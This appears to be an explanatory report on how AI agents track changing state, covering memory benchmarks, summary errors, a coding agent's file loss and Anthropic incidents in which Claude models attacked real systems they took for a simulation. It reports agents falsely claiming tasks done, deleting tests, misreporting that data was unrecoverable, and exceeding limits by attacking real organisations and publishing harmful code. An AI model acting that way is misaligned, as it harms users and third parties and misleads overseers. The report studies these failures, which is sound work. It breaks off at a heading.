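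The harness can also cause errors by leaving out part of the world state. The agents running Andon Labs' real machines talked to customers on Slack and saw only each person's display name. Some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's name and profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. To the agent, it looked as though the employee had approved the sale. Nobody placed the order with a supplier, because a person had to approve every purchase.

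## Agents that keep written records of a changing situation

Two agents in MerchantBench wrote a mistaken belief into memory and kept acting on it. But an agent that writes nothing down has to work out the current situation from its history at every step, and it can get that wrong too.

In August 2026, Fan and colleagues published StateMemBench, which tests whether agents use the current version of a fact. It contains 234 scripted conversations about shopping, personal finance or research, each spread over many sessions. In 190 of them, about 165 turns lead up to one question. The other 44 alternate between three storylines over about 600 turns and end with a three-part question, for a total of 322 graded answers. A program computes each correct answer before a language model writes the dialogue. It also computes the answer a careless reader would give, usually an outdated value, so that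 a reply can be graded as current, outdated or otherwise wrong.

### A total that nobody corrected

In one conversation, a shopper orders 10 snack packs a week and later remarks that two weeks' worth is 20. Several sessions later, the shopper cuts the weekly amount to 7. The final question is how many packs to order for a two-week school trip. The answer is 2 × 7 = 14, but an agent that looks up the last two-week total will find 20. That figure became stale when the weekly amount changed, but nobody withdrew it, so searching the conversation for a correction would not reveal the problem.

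Other conversations repeat an outdated choice so often that the current one is easy to miss. In 39 of the questions, the old value is still right despite a later, casual remark, so an agent that always takes the newest value will get these wrong.

With the whole conversation in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer 15% of the time and the careless reader's answer 64% of the time. On questions like the one about snack packs, it was right 6% of the time. The best model tested this way, GPT-5.4-Nano, reached 28%.

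These scores are low partly by design. Fan and colleagues kept most scenarios only if Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, made the intended mistake in at least three of five attempts. They also tested only small and medium-sized models, with reasoning switched off. StateMemBench is therefore better suited to comparing methods than to estimating how often agents make such mistakes.

### When every needed fact is in the prompt

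LongMemEval, an older set of questions about past conversations, gives a better idea of how common the problem is. This is the test in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had all the evidence in its prompt. Even so, two AI judges blamed an outdated or incomplete fact for 16 of its 36 failures. Those 16 failures are 5% of the 306 questions.

The judges often disagreed. DeepSeek-V4 applied the label to 23 of the 36 failures and GPT-4o to 20. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people also labelled 12 failures from three benchmarks, chosen to include many disputed cases. One person applied the label to one failure and the other to three, while the AI judge had applied it to six. The figure of 16 is therefore probably too high.

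At least one of the 16 failures did not involve an outdated fact. A user had mentioned three fish tanks: a 20-gallon tank discussed at length, a five-gallon tank, and a one-gallon tank set up for a friend's child, which came up only once, in a question about plants. When asked how many tanks the user had, including the one for the child, the model answered two. Across the test, the label applied to 10 of 14 failures on questions that drew on several sessions, but only 2 of 8 on questions about an updated fact. These numbers are small, but they suggest that piecing together a situation from scattered remarks may be harder than replacing an old value with a new one.

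Reasoning did not help here, although it had made models much more reliable at keeping a running total. On 50 questions that combined several sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 42 right without reasoning and 38 with it, a difference that chance could explain.

### Dependency links and recheck flags

Fan and colleagues also built a memory system, StateMem. After every turn, a language model writes any new facts as short entries and links each derived entry to the ones it came from. When a new fact replaces an old one, the model marks the old entry as superseded. Ordinary software then follows the links and flags the entries that depended on the old one. The external register for room swaps divided the work between model and software in a similar way. In the shopping example, the entry "20 packs for two weeks" would link to "10 packs a week". When the shopper changes 10 to 7, the software flags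 the two-week entry. The answering model receives the flag and an instruction to recalculate flagged values from current ones.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for the best competing method, which searches past turns for passages similar in meaning to the question. However, 49% of StateMem's answers were the ones a careless reader would give. Fan and colleagues regard the gain as an upper bound because they designed StateMem to counter the same kinds of mistake they built into the benchmark. On the full LongMemEval set, StateMem scored 65.6%, about the same as the model scored when given the whole conversation.

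They also tested the parts of the system separately.

| Version of StateMem, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Correct |
|---|---|
| Writes entries only | 17.4% |
| Also marks superseded entries | 29.8% |
| Full system | 36.3% |
| Full system without the instruction to recalculate | 30.1% |
| Full system without recheck flags | 37.3% |

The flags do not seem to explain the gain. Even on questions like the one about snack packs, for which flags seem ideal, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 35% with them and 38% without. The smaller Qwen-3.5-9B did benefit, scoring 21% with flags and 14% without. Flags can also cast doubt on values that are still correct. In the long conversations, they lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on questions where the old value should stand.

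In a simpler method, the model read the whole conversation and, before answering, listed in order every change to the values relevant to the question. It then applied a few rules, such as recalculating derived numbers instead of quoting them. On a sample of 60 questions, Qwen-3.5-9B got at least 57% right this way, compared with 28% for StateMem. Asking for an ordinary summary of the same length got 25% to 35%, so the gain came from tracing the changes and applying the rules, not from writing more. But this method requires the whole conversation to fit in the prompt, and agents most need a record when the conversation is too long to fit.

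### A record with a checker

Progression of States, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps a fuller record and checks every change to it. The record lists entities (the objects and agents involved in the task), describes the state of each in plain language, and notes the relations between them. Each state and relation has a source and a level of confidence. The record also lists the gaps that remain before the goal, divided into things to find out and things to do. The agent works on one gap at a time. For the warehouse agent, an entity might be the lamp shelf and its state "holds 88 lamps". The gaps might be to find out whether the latest delivery was complete and to send 30 lamps to a customer.

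After each action, the agent drafts an update to the record. A checker looks for contradictions within the draft, and between the draft and what the agent has observed. If it finds any, the agent goes back to the evidence and revises the draft before saving it.

The framework also detects when the agent is stuck, using a score computed over a window of recent steps:

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of the gaps open at the start of the window that stayed open throughout. S is the share of steps that brought no progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the record returned to an earlier form. The framework calculates H separately for the two kinds of gap and uses the lower result. Suppose an agent's only open gap is the location of a mug, and it has made progress in one of the last five steps. Then P is 1, S is 0.8 and, if the relevant part of the record has not returned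 to an earlier form, H is 0.2. When H falls to a set threshold, the framework prompts the agent to stop repeating an ineffective action, break out of a loop or return to the gap it was working on, depending on the pattern. It also prompts the agent to seek new evidence or change something in the world, depending on the kind of gap.

This works only if the record still lists the gap. The vending-machine agent that believed its business had closed might have recorded that nothing was left to do, which would make P 0 and H a perfect 1.

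Luo and colleagues tested the framework on four benchmarks with three models, and it scored higher than every alternative in all 12 combinations. The table shows results for Qwen3.7-Plus on three of the benchmarks. In LOCA-Bench, agents use software tools to do office and data tasks. In RCA-100 they diagnose software faults, and in ClinDiag they diagnose medical cases.

| Benchmark | Raw history | Best other method | Full framework | Without checker | Without stuck detection |
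|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 44.6% | 48.2% |
| RCA-100 | 24.3% | 28.2% | 38.8% | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| ClinDiag | 38.9% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 42.4% |

On LOCA-Bench, an unchecked record gave almost no benefit over the raw history. Qwen3.7-Plus scored only one point higher with it, GLM-5.3 did no better (62.7% against 62.9%), and Kimi-K3 did slightly worse (67.4% against 69.7%). With the checker, all three scored between 4 and 13 points higher than with the raw history. The checker made the least difference on ClinDiag, where the agent only asks questions, which do not change the patient's condition.

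The framework's advantage was greatest in large environments. When the descriptions in LOCA-Bench reached 256,000 tokens, the framework beat the best alternative by 11 to 16 points.

Some of the gain may come from extra computing, because every method got the same number of actions but not the same number of tokens. On RCA-100, the agent itself used 21% fewer tokens with the framework than with the raw history, but maintaining and checking the record used far more tokens than this saved. The checker runs on the same language model as the agent. If both misread an observation in the same way, the checker will miss the error, much as happened on the Royal Majesty, where the receiver and autopilot relied on the same compass and speed log.

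### Asking what is uncertain

An agent with a list of things to find out still has to decide where to look first. In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested whether agents do better if they can query an explicit belief state. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, an agent could ask where a mug was and receive a list of possible places with probabilities. A program first gave equal probability to every place where the game can put a mug. Whenever the agent searched a place and found no mug, the program set that place's probability to zero and rescaled the rest to total 100%. With ten possible places, each starts at 10%, and after the agent has searched two without finding a mug, each of the other eight rises to 12.5%.

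Kumar and colleagues combined this with a second program that rejected impossible actions, and tested the combination on three text games. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all completed more of their tasks, finished them in fewer steps, or both. Sonnet was already close to the maximum in two games and gained little there. It improved substantially in the third, BabyAI, where the agent moves around a grid and sees only part of it at a time.

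To test whether the agents had simply benefited from better notes, the researchers built a version that recorded everything the agent had seen but included no beliefs about the rest. If the agent asked for an object it had not found, this version replied only that nobody had observed it yet. Agents did consistently better with the belief state than with this version.

However, the belief state also contained the game's rules about where objects can start, which the memory-only version lacked. In one task, Sonnet had to find an egg that the game had put in a garbage can. Without the belief state, it used up all its actions searching cupboards, shelves and drawers, some of which could never have held an egg. With the belief state, it received a list of valid places, tried the sensible ones first and then checked the garbage can. Much of the help in this case came from knowledge about the game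 that record-keeping could not have provided.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested whether the probabilities themselves helped. They changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to start in some places than in others, then compared the full belief state with a version that listed the same places in random order without probabilities. Agents succeeded about equally often with both versions but took fewer steps with the probabilities.

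The researchers wrote each belief model by hand for a single game. They showed that an accurate belief state is useful, but not how an agent could build one for an office or a large program.

### What summaries leave out

Most long-running agents depend on a much cruder written record, the summary that a language model writes during compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long tasks, because models become less accurate as their input grows, even when it contains all the relevant information. It reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads, long before the context window is full.

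When Fan and colleagues had a model summarise conversations in 250 words without seeing the question, it answered worse than with no summary. It also gave the answer expected of a careless reader more often than in any other condition of the experiment.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how replacing an agent's history with a summary affects its work. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and interrupted one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. One of 12 models summarised the history in about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the same point with the summary in place of the history. The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models.

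This may overstate the damage in ordinary use. The agent was allowed only as many actions as the successful run had needed from that point, so even an agent with its full history might sometimes have run out of actions. Many of the histories were also short. The coding runs averaged 8,800 tokens, which would rarely need compaction.

The difference between kinds of task is more informative than the average. The table shows the share of tasks completed. The first two columns of results are averages over the 12 models. In the last two columns, the agent received neither a summary nor its history.

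| Point of interruption | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, current files only | Coding, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Agents interrupted later did worse on search tasks but better on coding tasks. A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so more has to be preserved in the summary as the search goes on. A coding agent's progress is also in the files. When the interruption came three-quarters of the way through, an agent with no memory of its work completed 72% of the tasks starting from the current files, compared with 16% starting from the original ones. Reading the files gives the agent an external check on its record, because they show what it actually changed even if its own account is wrong. A summary can add what the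 files don't show, such as approaches the agent has rejected. But when the interruption came a quarter of the way through, agents did slightly worse with a summary than without one.

Chen and colleagues also compared the summaries with the original histories from failed runs. When a summary left out something essential, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries presented a tentative conclusion as settled in 57% of the runs that ended too early, compared with 46% of those that ran out of actions. These are associations among failed runs, so they do not prove that a particular error caused a particular failure.

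Lost facts may be only part of the problem. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that agents in AppWorld, a set of tasks using simulated apps, can retrieve earlier information by querying the apps again. At moderate context sizes, dropping the oldest history also worked about as well as summarising it, though dropping it discards far more. The paper's explanation is that an agent can lose its place in the task even when it can still retrieve the facts.

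### Next steps that the summary made up

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, suggest how a summary can mislead an agent about where it is in a task. They collected the summary-writing instructions used by 29 agent systems and found that 21 of the systems tell the summarising model to include decisions or next steps as well as facts. The summary then mixes what the agent observed with what the summarising model inferred, and the agent cannot tell them apart.

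Min and Chen then examined summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in AppWorld in the format used by OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. They used another model to judge whether each entry had a source in the apps' output or in the previous summary. Only 3% of entries recording exact identifiers lacked a source, compared with 68% of tasks listed as still to do and 86% of requests listed as awaiting an answer. The judge tended to miss genuine sources, so these shares are upper bounds.

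In one task, a user asked the agent to copy yesterday's habit log for today, "except I did not meditate today". Each habit in the log is marked yes or no, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to "no". The summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line, even though the user's original request was still in the prompt. The agent failed in two of three runs and succeeded in the third with the same summary entry.

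The researchers used language models to trace 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, and two separate rounds of tracing agreed on every run. In 29 of the runs, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any output from the apps, and another three contradicted an output.

Agents in successful runs follow their summaries too, so this does not show that unsupported entries are usually wrong. Min and Chen estimate that 91% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92% of supported ones. Better evidence comes from a filter that deleted entries without a source, which raised the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three runs from 64% to 73%. With the full history, the share was 79%. The filter also raised consistency by 2 to 7 percentage points in the other three combinations of model and benchmark.

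Deleting entries helped even though most of them were correct. The likely reason is that the agent could work out its next steps again from the user's request, so it lost little when the filter removed a correct entry and gained a lot when it removed a wrong one. Removing a correct entry did sometimes cause failures. In one task, the filter deleted a correct note about who should receive a text message. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the instructions, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs.

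The filter also accepts the previous summary as a source, so a false entry that gets through once will count as supported the next time.

In the unfiltered summaries, only about a fifth of the unsupported entries about decisions and next steps reappeared in the next summary, and 5% were still there three summaries later. But each new summary contained about four such entries, because the model kept writing new ones. The main danger here was new mistakes that the agent acted on before they disappeared, rather than old ones that stayed in the record.

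### When a record helps

A simple model shows when an agent is better off with a record than with its history alone. Suppose that, at each step, a correct entry has a chance e of becoming wrong, and a check has a chance c of putting a wrong entry right. In the long run, the entry is wrong for a share of the time equal to

e / (e + c)

If e is 1% and c is 10%, the entry is wrong about 9% of the time. If c is only 2%, it is wrong 33% of the time, and without any checks it eventually goes wrong and stays wrong. If the agent could instead work out the same fact from its history at every step, and would be wrong 15% of the time, then keeping the record would help when c is 10% but not when c is 2%.

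This fits the results on LOCA-Bench, where the record helped only when combined with the checker. It also suggests that a record should help a model less if the model reads its history well. In ALFWorld, Progression of States helped Qwen3.7-Plus far more than GLM-5.3, which already did well from its raw history. The advantage should return when the history becomes too long to read reliably, as it did in the largest LOCA-Bench environments.

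The model treats every entry alike, but some are much easier to replace than others. An agent can usually work out its next step again from its instructions, but it may be unable to recover an order number once the harness discards the output that contained it. This is a reason to preserve observations more carefully than plans. Min and Chen's filter did roughly that, keeping at least 93% of exact identifiers but at most 65% of the listed remaining tasks.

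An agent can also keep the complete history outside its context window, as Anthropic's managed agents do, and reread it when a question arises. It can then correct mistakes in a summary by checking the original observations. The more it has to reread, the more input tokens it uses. When Fan and colleagues had models trace changes through the whole conversation, each answer typically took 8,600 input tokens on StateMemBench and 87,000 on LongMemEval.

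## A coding agent that moved files into a folder that did not exist

A coding agent can check its record of its work against the files, but only if it looks in the right place. On 21 July 2025, an agent tried to move a user's files to a folder that did not exist, then checked only the original folder.

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, according to Slashdot, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which draws on Gupta's own analysis, reports that the agent could not rename the folder from inside it, so it set out to create the new folder and then move the files. The command to create the folder failed, but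 the agent carried on as if it had worked. Gupta couldn't find the new folder. When he asked the agent to reverse the moves, it couldn't find the files and told him that it had lost his data.

### How moving one file can erase another

If the destination is an existing folder, the Windows move command puts the file inside it. If nothing with that name exists, the command renames the file to that name. Gupta concluded that the command had given all his files the same name in turn, each overwriting the one before. The table shows how this would work with three files.

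| Command | The agent's account | What is on the disk, if Gupta is right |
|---|---|---|
| Create the new folder | An empty new folder | No new folder |
| Move file A | A is in the new folder | A has the name meant for the folder |
| Move file B | A and B are in the new folder | B has replaced A |
| Move file C | A, B and C are in the new folder | C has replaced B |
| List the old folder | Empty, as expected | Empty |

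After the first move, file A still exists under an odd name, so nothing is lost until the second move. The agent could have found the error after the first command by listing the directory where the new folder should have been. Doing so before the second move would have saved every file.

Vanlightly writes in *Remediation*, a blog post based partly on the transcript, that the agent instead listed the old folder after the moves, found it empty and declared that stage complete. The old folder would have been empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another, so the listing could not show which had happened.

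The agent had tried to create the new folder outside the project folder, and it later said that its security settings prevented it from searching there. It may have been unable to check whether the new folder existed, but it could still have asked Gupta to look before it moved any files.

### What rests on Gupta's account

The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* cites Gupta's report as the source for the events and calls the log "purported". Vanlightly's reading of the transcript supports the order of events, but Gupta's explanation of how the files disappeared is less certain. He wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had analysed the incident with the help of AI. The agent's confession is also weak evidence, because it contains only a guess that the command to create the folder had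 "likely failed silently".

Commenters on Hacker News, in a discussion reproduced on frontpage, disputed the explanation. The agent had used a wildcard to move all the files with one command. One commenter said that the command fails on Windows if the destination folder is missing, and another said that Windows creates the folder. If the files had overwritten one another, the last one should have remained under the folder's name, but a commenter who studied the output found no sign of that file. According to Microsoft's documentation, the move command asks for confirmation before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script. Gemini CLI may have run the command from such a script, but nobody in the discussion established this.

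Moving a single file to a missing folder renames the file, so a series of single moves could cause the loss that Gupta described. It is unclear whether this happened to his files.

### One missed failure is enough

The Royal Majesty took 33 hours to drift 17 miles off course, whereas the coding agent's account was wrong after one command. The error did not need to grow to cause damage, even if the agent carried out every later move exactly as planned. If Gupta's explanation is right, moving n files this way destroys n − 1 of them. The loss depends on how many irreversible actions the agent takes before its next useful check, so even a very short task can end badly.

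A programmer can write a script that stops when a command fails. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains that in an agent loop, the failure reaches the model only as text in its history, and the model decides what to do next. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) catalogues a similar failure, in which the system denies permission for a shell command, but the agent misses the error and issues further commands that depend on the change the denied command would have made.

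An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a command failed when it took effect. For example, if a payment command times out but still goes through, an agent that retries it might pay the same bill twice.

### Failures in steps that change the environment

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, investigated whether failures depend mainly on actions that change the environment. They used τ-Bench, in which agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. They called actions such as cancelling a booking "mutating" and actions such as looking one up "non-mutating". For each run, they counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind the agent took than in a successful run of the same task. They then fitted a logistic regression:

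log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b·m + c·k

Here q is the probability of success, m is the difference in mutating actions, k is the difference in non-mutating actions, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Increasing m by one multiplies the odds of success, q / (1 − q), by e^b. The table shows these multipliers.

| Model and task | Per mutating action | Per non-mutating action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
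| GPT-5, airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

With the odds multipliers for Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, one extra or missing mutating action would reduce an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) to 14%, while one extra or missing non-mutating action would reduce it to 76%. Mutating actions made up only 14–18% of all steps.

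*LemonHarness Technical Report* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites SABER for the claim that each mutating deviation lowers the odds of success by 57–82%. That range appears in SABER's discussion, but its regression gives 55–96%.

Part of the result follows from τ-Bench scoring a run largely by the final contents of a database, which an extra cancellation usually changes and an extra lookup cannot. The regression also uses only the number of actions, not their effects. An agent that cancels the wrong booking instead of the right one has a difference of zero, while one that gives up before making a required change has a difference of one. The results don't show where the mistakes began, since an agent may cancel a booking because it misread a rule several steps earlier. They also come only from customer service, so the multipliers may not apply to work with files.

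Cuadron and colleagues then added safeguards at the steps that change data. A second model reminded the agent of the rules and asked the user, played by another model, to confirm the action. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58% to 68% with reminders, 69% with confirmation and 79% with both. On the corrected retail tasks, either safeguard alone raised it from 67% to about 81%, but both together raised it to 78%. GPT-5 gained two to three percentage points on the corrected tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 gained eight points on the airline tasks but lost one on the retail tasks.

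The user had to confirm an action in roughly one turn in six. Confirmation can catch an action the user does not want, but it may not catch an agent's mistake about the environment. Gupta wanted the agent to move his files, so he would probably have approved the moves.

### Agents that report unfinished work as done

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. The agents used Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. Over two weeks, 20 researchers worked with them and tried to make them fail.

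In several of the case studies, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. For example, agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the information was gone. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study does not show how often agents make false reports in normal use.

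Coding agents make similar mistakes. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that overlooked error messages or failed tests and submitted their work anyway. One deleted the test script while the errors remained. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) lists eight common types of error, including one in which an agent is confident it has completed the key steps but does not verify them.

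A supervisor who reads only the agent's report is likely to miss such errors, because the agent bases the report on the same mistaken account that guided its actions. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks, and reports success on every task it completes and on 80% of those it fails. About 8% of the tasks it reports as done have failed, which is only slightly below the overall failure rate. A supervisor who trusts the report may also stop checking and start other work that depends on the result.

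An agent can also wrongly report that a problem cannot be fixed. Vanlightly describes how an agent from the software company Replit deleted user Jason Lemkin's live database and told him that he could not restore it. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered his data.

The safest approach is to judge the work by the state of the system. *MiRL* (2026) describes training tasks in which an agent runs commands in a container (an isolated computing environment) and a test suite then checks the container's final state. A supervisor can do the same, provided the agent cannot edit or delete the tests.

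### Checking before and after an action

Many of the safeguards programmers use against failed commands also work for agents. One is a precondition check, which tests whether an action's requirements hold before running it. For Gupta's files, the check would have been whether the destination was an existing folder. The command itself can sometimes do this. One commenter on the incident showed that if a backslash follows the folder's name, Windows reports an error instead of renaming the file. A check built into a tool adds almost no overhead, whereas one that the model has to request takes another round of the agent loop.

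Another safeguard is to read back the result after a change. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta's analysis blamed the agent for not doing this after it tried to create the folder. Reading back once after every mutating action would increase the number of steps by 14–18% if such actions were as common as in τ-Bench.

Whether an agent should check that a new folder exists depends on how much work an unnoticed failure could destroy. If folder creation fails unnoticed once in 1,000 attempts and each failure destroys eight hours of work, the average loss is about 29 seconds per attempt, so a five-second check is worthwhile. If the lost work would take only a minute to redo, the average loss is 0.06 seconds and the check is not worthwhile.

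If several people or agents share the files, a check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. A tool can catch this by giving each file a version number. For example, the agent reads version 7 of a file and sends an edit that applies only to version 7. If a colleague has since saved version 8, the tool rejects the edit. The agent must then read the file again and redo its work, which can mean a lot of repeated work when many people edit the same file.

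A simpler rule is never to overwrite an existing file. If Gupta's explanation is right, this would have saved his files. The Linux version of the move command has one option that enforces this rule and another that keeps a copy of the old file under a different name.

### Trial runs and backups

A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. For a series of moves to a missing folder, it could show that several files would get the same name. tianpan.co (2026) also describes staged commits, in which the system holds an agent's proposed changes until a person or an automatic check approves them. Both methods cause delays and need tools that support them. A dry run is useful only if it works from the real files rather than the agent's account of them.

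Tianpan.co recommends attaching a unique key to each action so that the agent can safely repeat a command after a timeout. If the agent resends a request with the same key, the tool returns the original result instead of acting twice.

Backups allow recovery when the other safeguards fail. Vanlightly recommends keeping read-only backups, earlier versions of data, and a log of every operation. These take up storage, and restoring a backup loses any work done since it was made. Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, because an agent that can delete a project can also delete a version history in the same folder. Some actions can't be undone from a backup, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

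In the basic agent loop, the agent reads back the result of a change only if the model asks for it. Ren and colleagues' LemonHarness adds more control. It makes the agent use structured tools for changes such as writing files, confines those changes to one workspace, and records the results for the model to use later. With GPT-5.5, it solved 87% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. LemonHarness also manages the agent's time and gives it general rules, so this score does not show how much the structured tools helped.

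Asking the user for permission is a common safeguard, but Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code's users can choose which actions require it, and that some let the agent make more decisions by itself, partly to save time. Limiting the agent to a project folder protects everything outside the folder, but Gupta's files were inside. A move command that refuses to overwrite files would protect them without interrupting the user.

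## Claude models told that real systems were a simulation

The coding agent on Gupta's computer went wrong at its first command. In some of Anthropic's 2026 security tests, the prompt gave Claude models a false picture of their situation before they did anything.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve secret information, the flag. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing partner that supplied the exercises, the machines did have internet access. While searching for the flag, the models reached the systems of real organisations and attacked them.

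Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents in six runs. Each involved a different model and a different organisation. A fourth incident, from January, was found in August in transcripts that the first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

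The models started from the false premise that everything within reach was part of a simulation, so the error was present in full from the first action and did not accumulate over the 10 to 34 working hours that the runs lasted. They encountered plenty of evidence against the premise, but it swayed only some of them.

### What the models concluded

| Model | Evidence that the systems were real | What it concluded | How the run ended |
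|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A working website with hundreds of users | The company was real but belonged to the exercise | In the run studied most closely, it continued until it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Genuine security certificates, checks against bots, outside machines running its code | The whole internet was simulated | It continued until the session timed out |
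| Internal research model | Genuine certificates, later a real company's name | The internet was a sealed replica, until it recognised the company | It stopped its attack |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines with no clear link to the exercise | The machines belonged to the exercise | It continued until it had used up its tokens |

Early on, while planning to publish harmful code in a public software registry, Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. In a later test that Anthropic describes, a Claude model stated the assumption that probably led to this mistake, that the real year was 2025. The research model similarly wondered whether it was inside a "future-dated" replica. The models' idea of the date had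 apparently become outdated since their training, and they used it to dismiss accurate evidence.

After Mythos 5 published the code, 15 outside systems ran it within an hour. The model mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise and then entered a real security company's database.

In July, Anthropic saw tentative signs of progress across the three models then known to be involved, but warned that three isolated incidents could not establish it. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that a system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that the system was real but convinced itself otherwise. The research model, the newest, stopped without being prompted.

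The September tests weakened that comparison. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

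### Trust in the instructions

The models had some reason to believe the prompt. Designers of security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic website is only weak evidence against a simulation.

An agent with a belief state would give the prompt a lot of weight but still change its mind after enough contrary evidence. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that the internet is simulated, then sees three independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely on the real internet as on a simulated one. The odds that the internet is real rise from 1:99 to 125:99, a probability of about 56%. Trust in the prompt can therefore explain a slow response to evidence, but it can explain a complete lack of response only if the agent treats the premise as certain.

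When Anthropic paused the run and asked Opus 4.7 whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time, so trust in the claim about the internet does not explain its behaviour either. But it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation to access the system. It had inferred this from being able to reach the site and from the company's name, which was almost identical to that of the fictional target. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

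The model's mistake was about the scope of the exercise. Anthropic edited the transcript and reran the model from there. Adding a record that showed the business was years old barely changed how often the model acted on the site (67% of reruns, compared with 69% without it). A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

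### Evidence read in the light of the premise

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. A displaced ant that follows its old home vector has had no sign that it was moved. Mythos 5 had many signs that the systems were real, but it took most of them as proof of how elaborate the simulation was, much as an overconfident filter rejects a correct position fix.

To measure this, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation, and these instances judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted new evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning after only 1% of actions. The corresponding figures were 66% and 31% for the part of the research model's run that it spent testing whether its internet was real.

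These gaps reflect more than bias. The separate instances had not seen the prompt, which would have made even an unbiased reader lean towards a simulation. They were also asked the question directly, whereas Mythos 5's reasoning in the run did not address it after 27% of actions. The research model gives the fairer comparison because it was already considering the question.

The timing is better evidence of bias. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the code, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the code at about action 1,400. Throughout the run, the model kept receiving signs that it was on the real internet. So it grew more confident in the simulation premise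 even though the premise was no more wrong at the end than at the start.

Compaction had inconsistent effects. The model almost stopped acknowledging possible harm after the first compaction, but the rate of acknowledgment rose to about 40% after the second. A summary can preserve a false premise or drop some of the reasoning that supported it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same one-sidedness in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Mythos 5 attacked a project run by a real software maintainer, whom it described as simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for AI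 coding assistants, though human programmers also use such assistants. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless mistakes should have favoured both conclusions, so this was a bias.

### Pressure to finish the task

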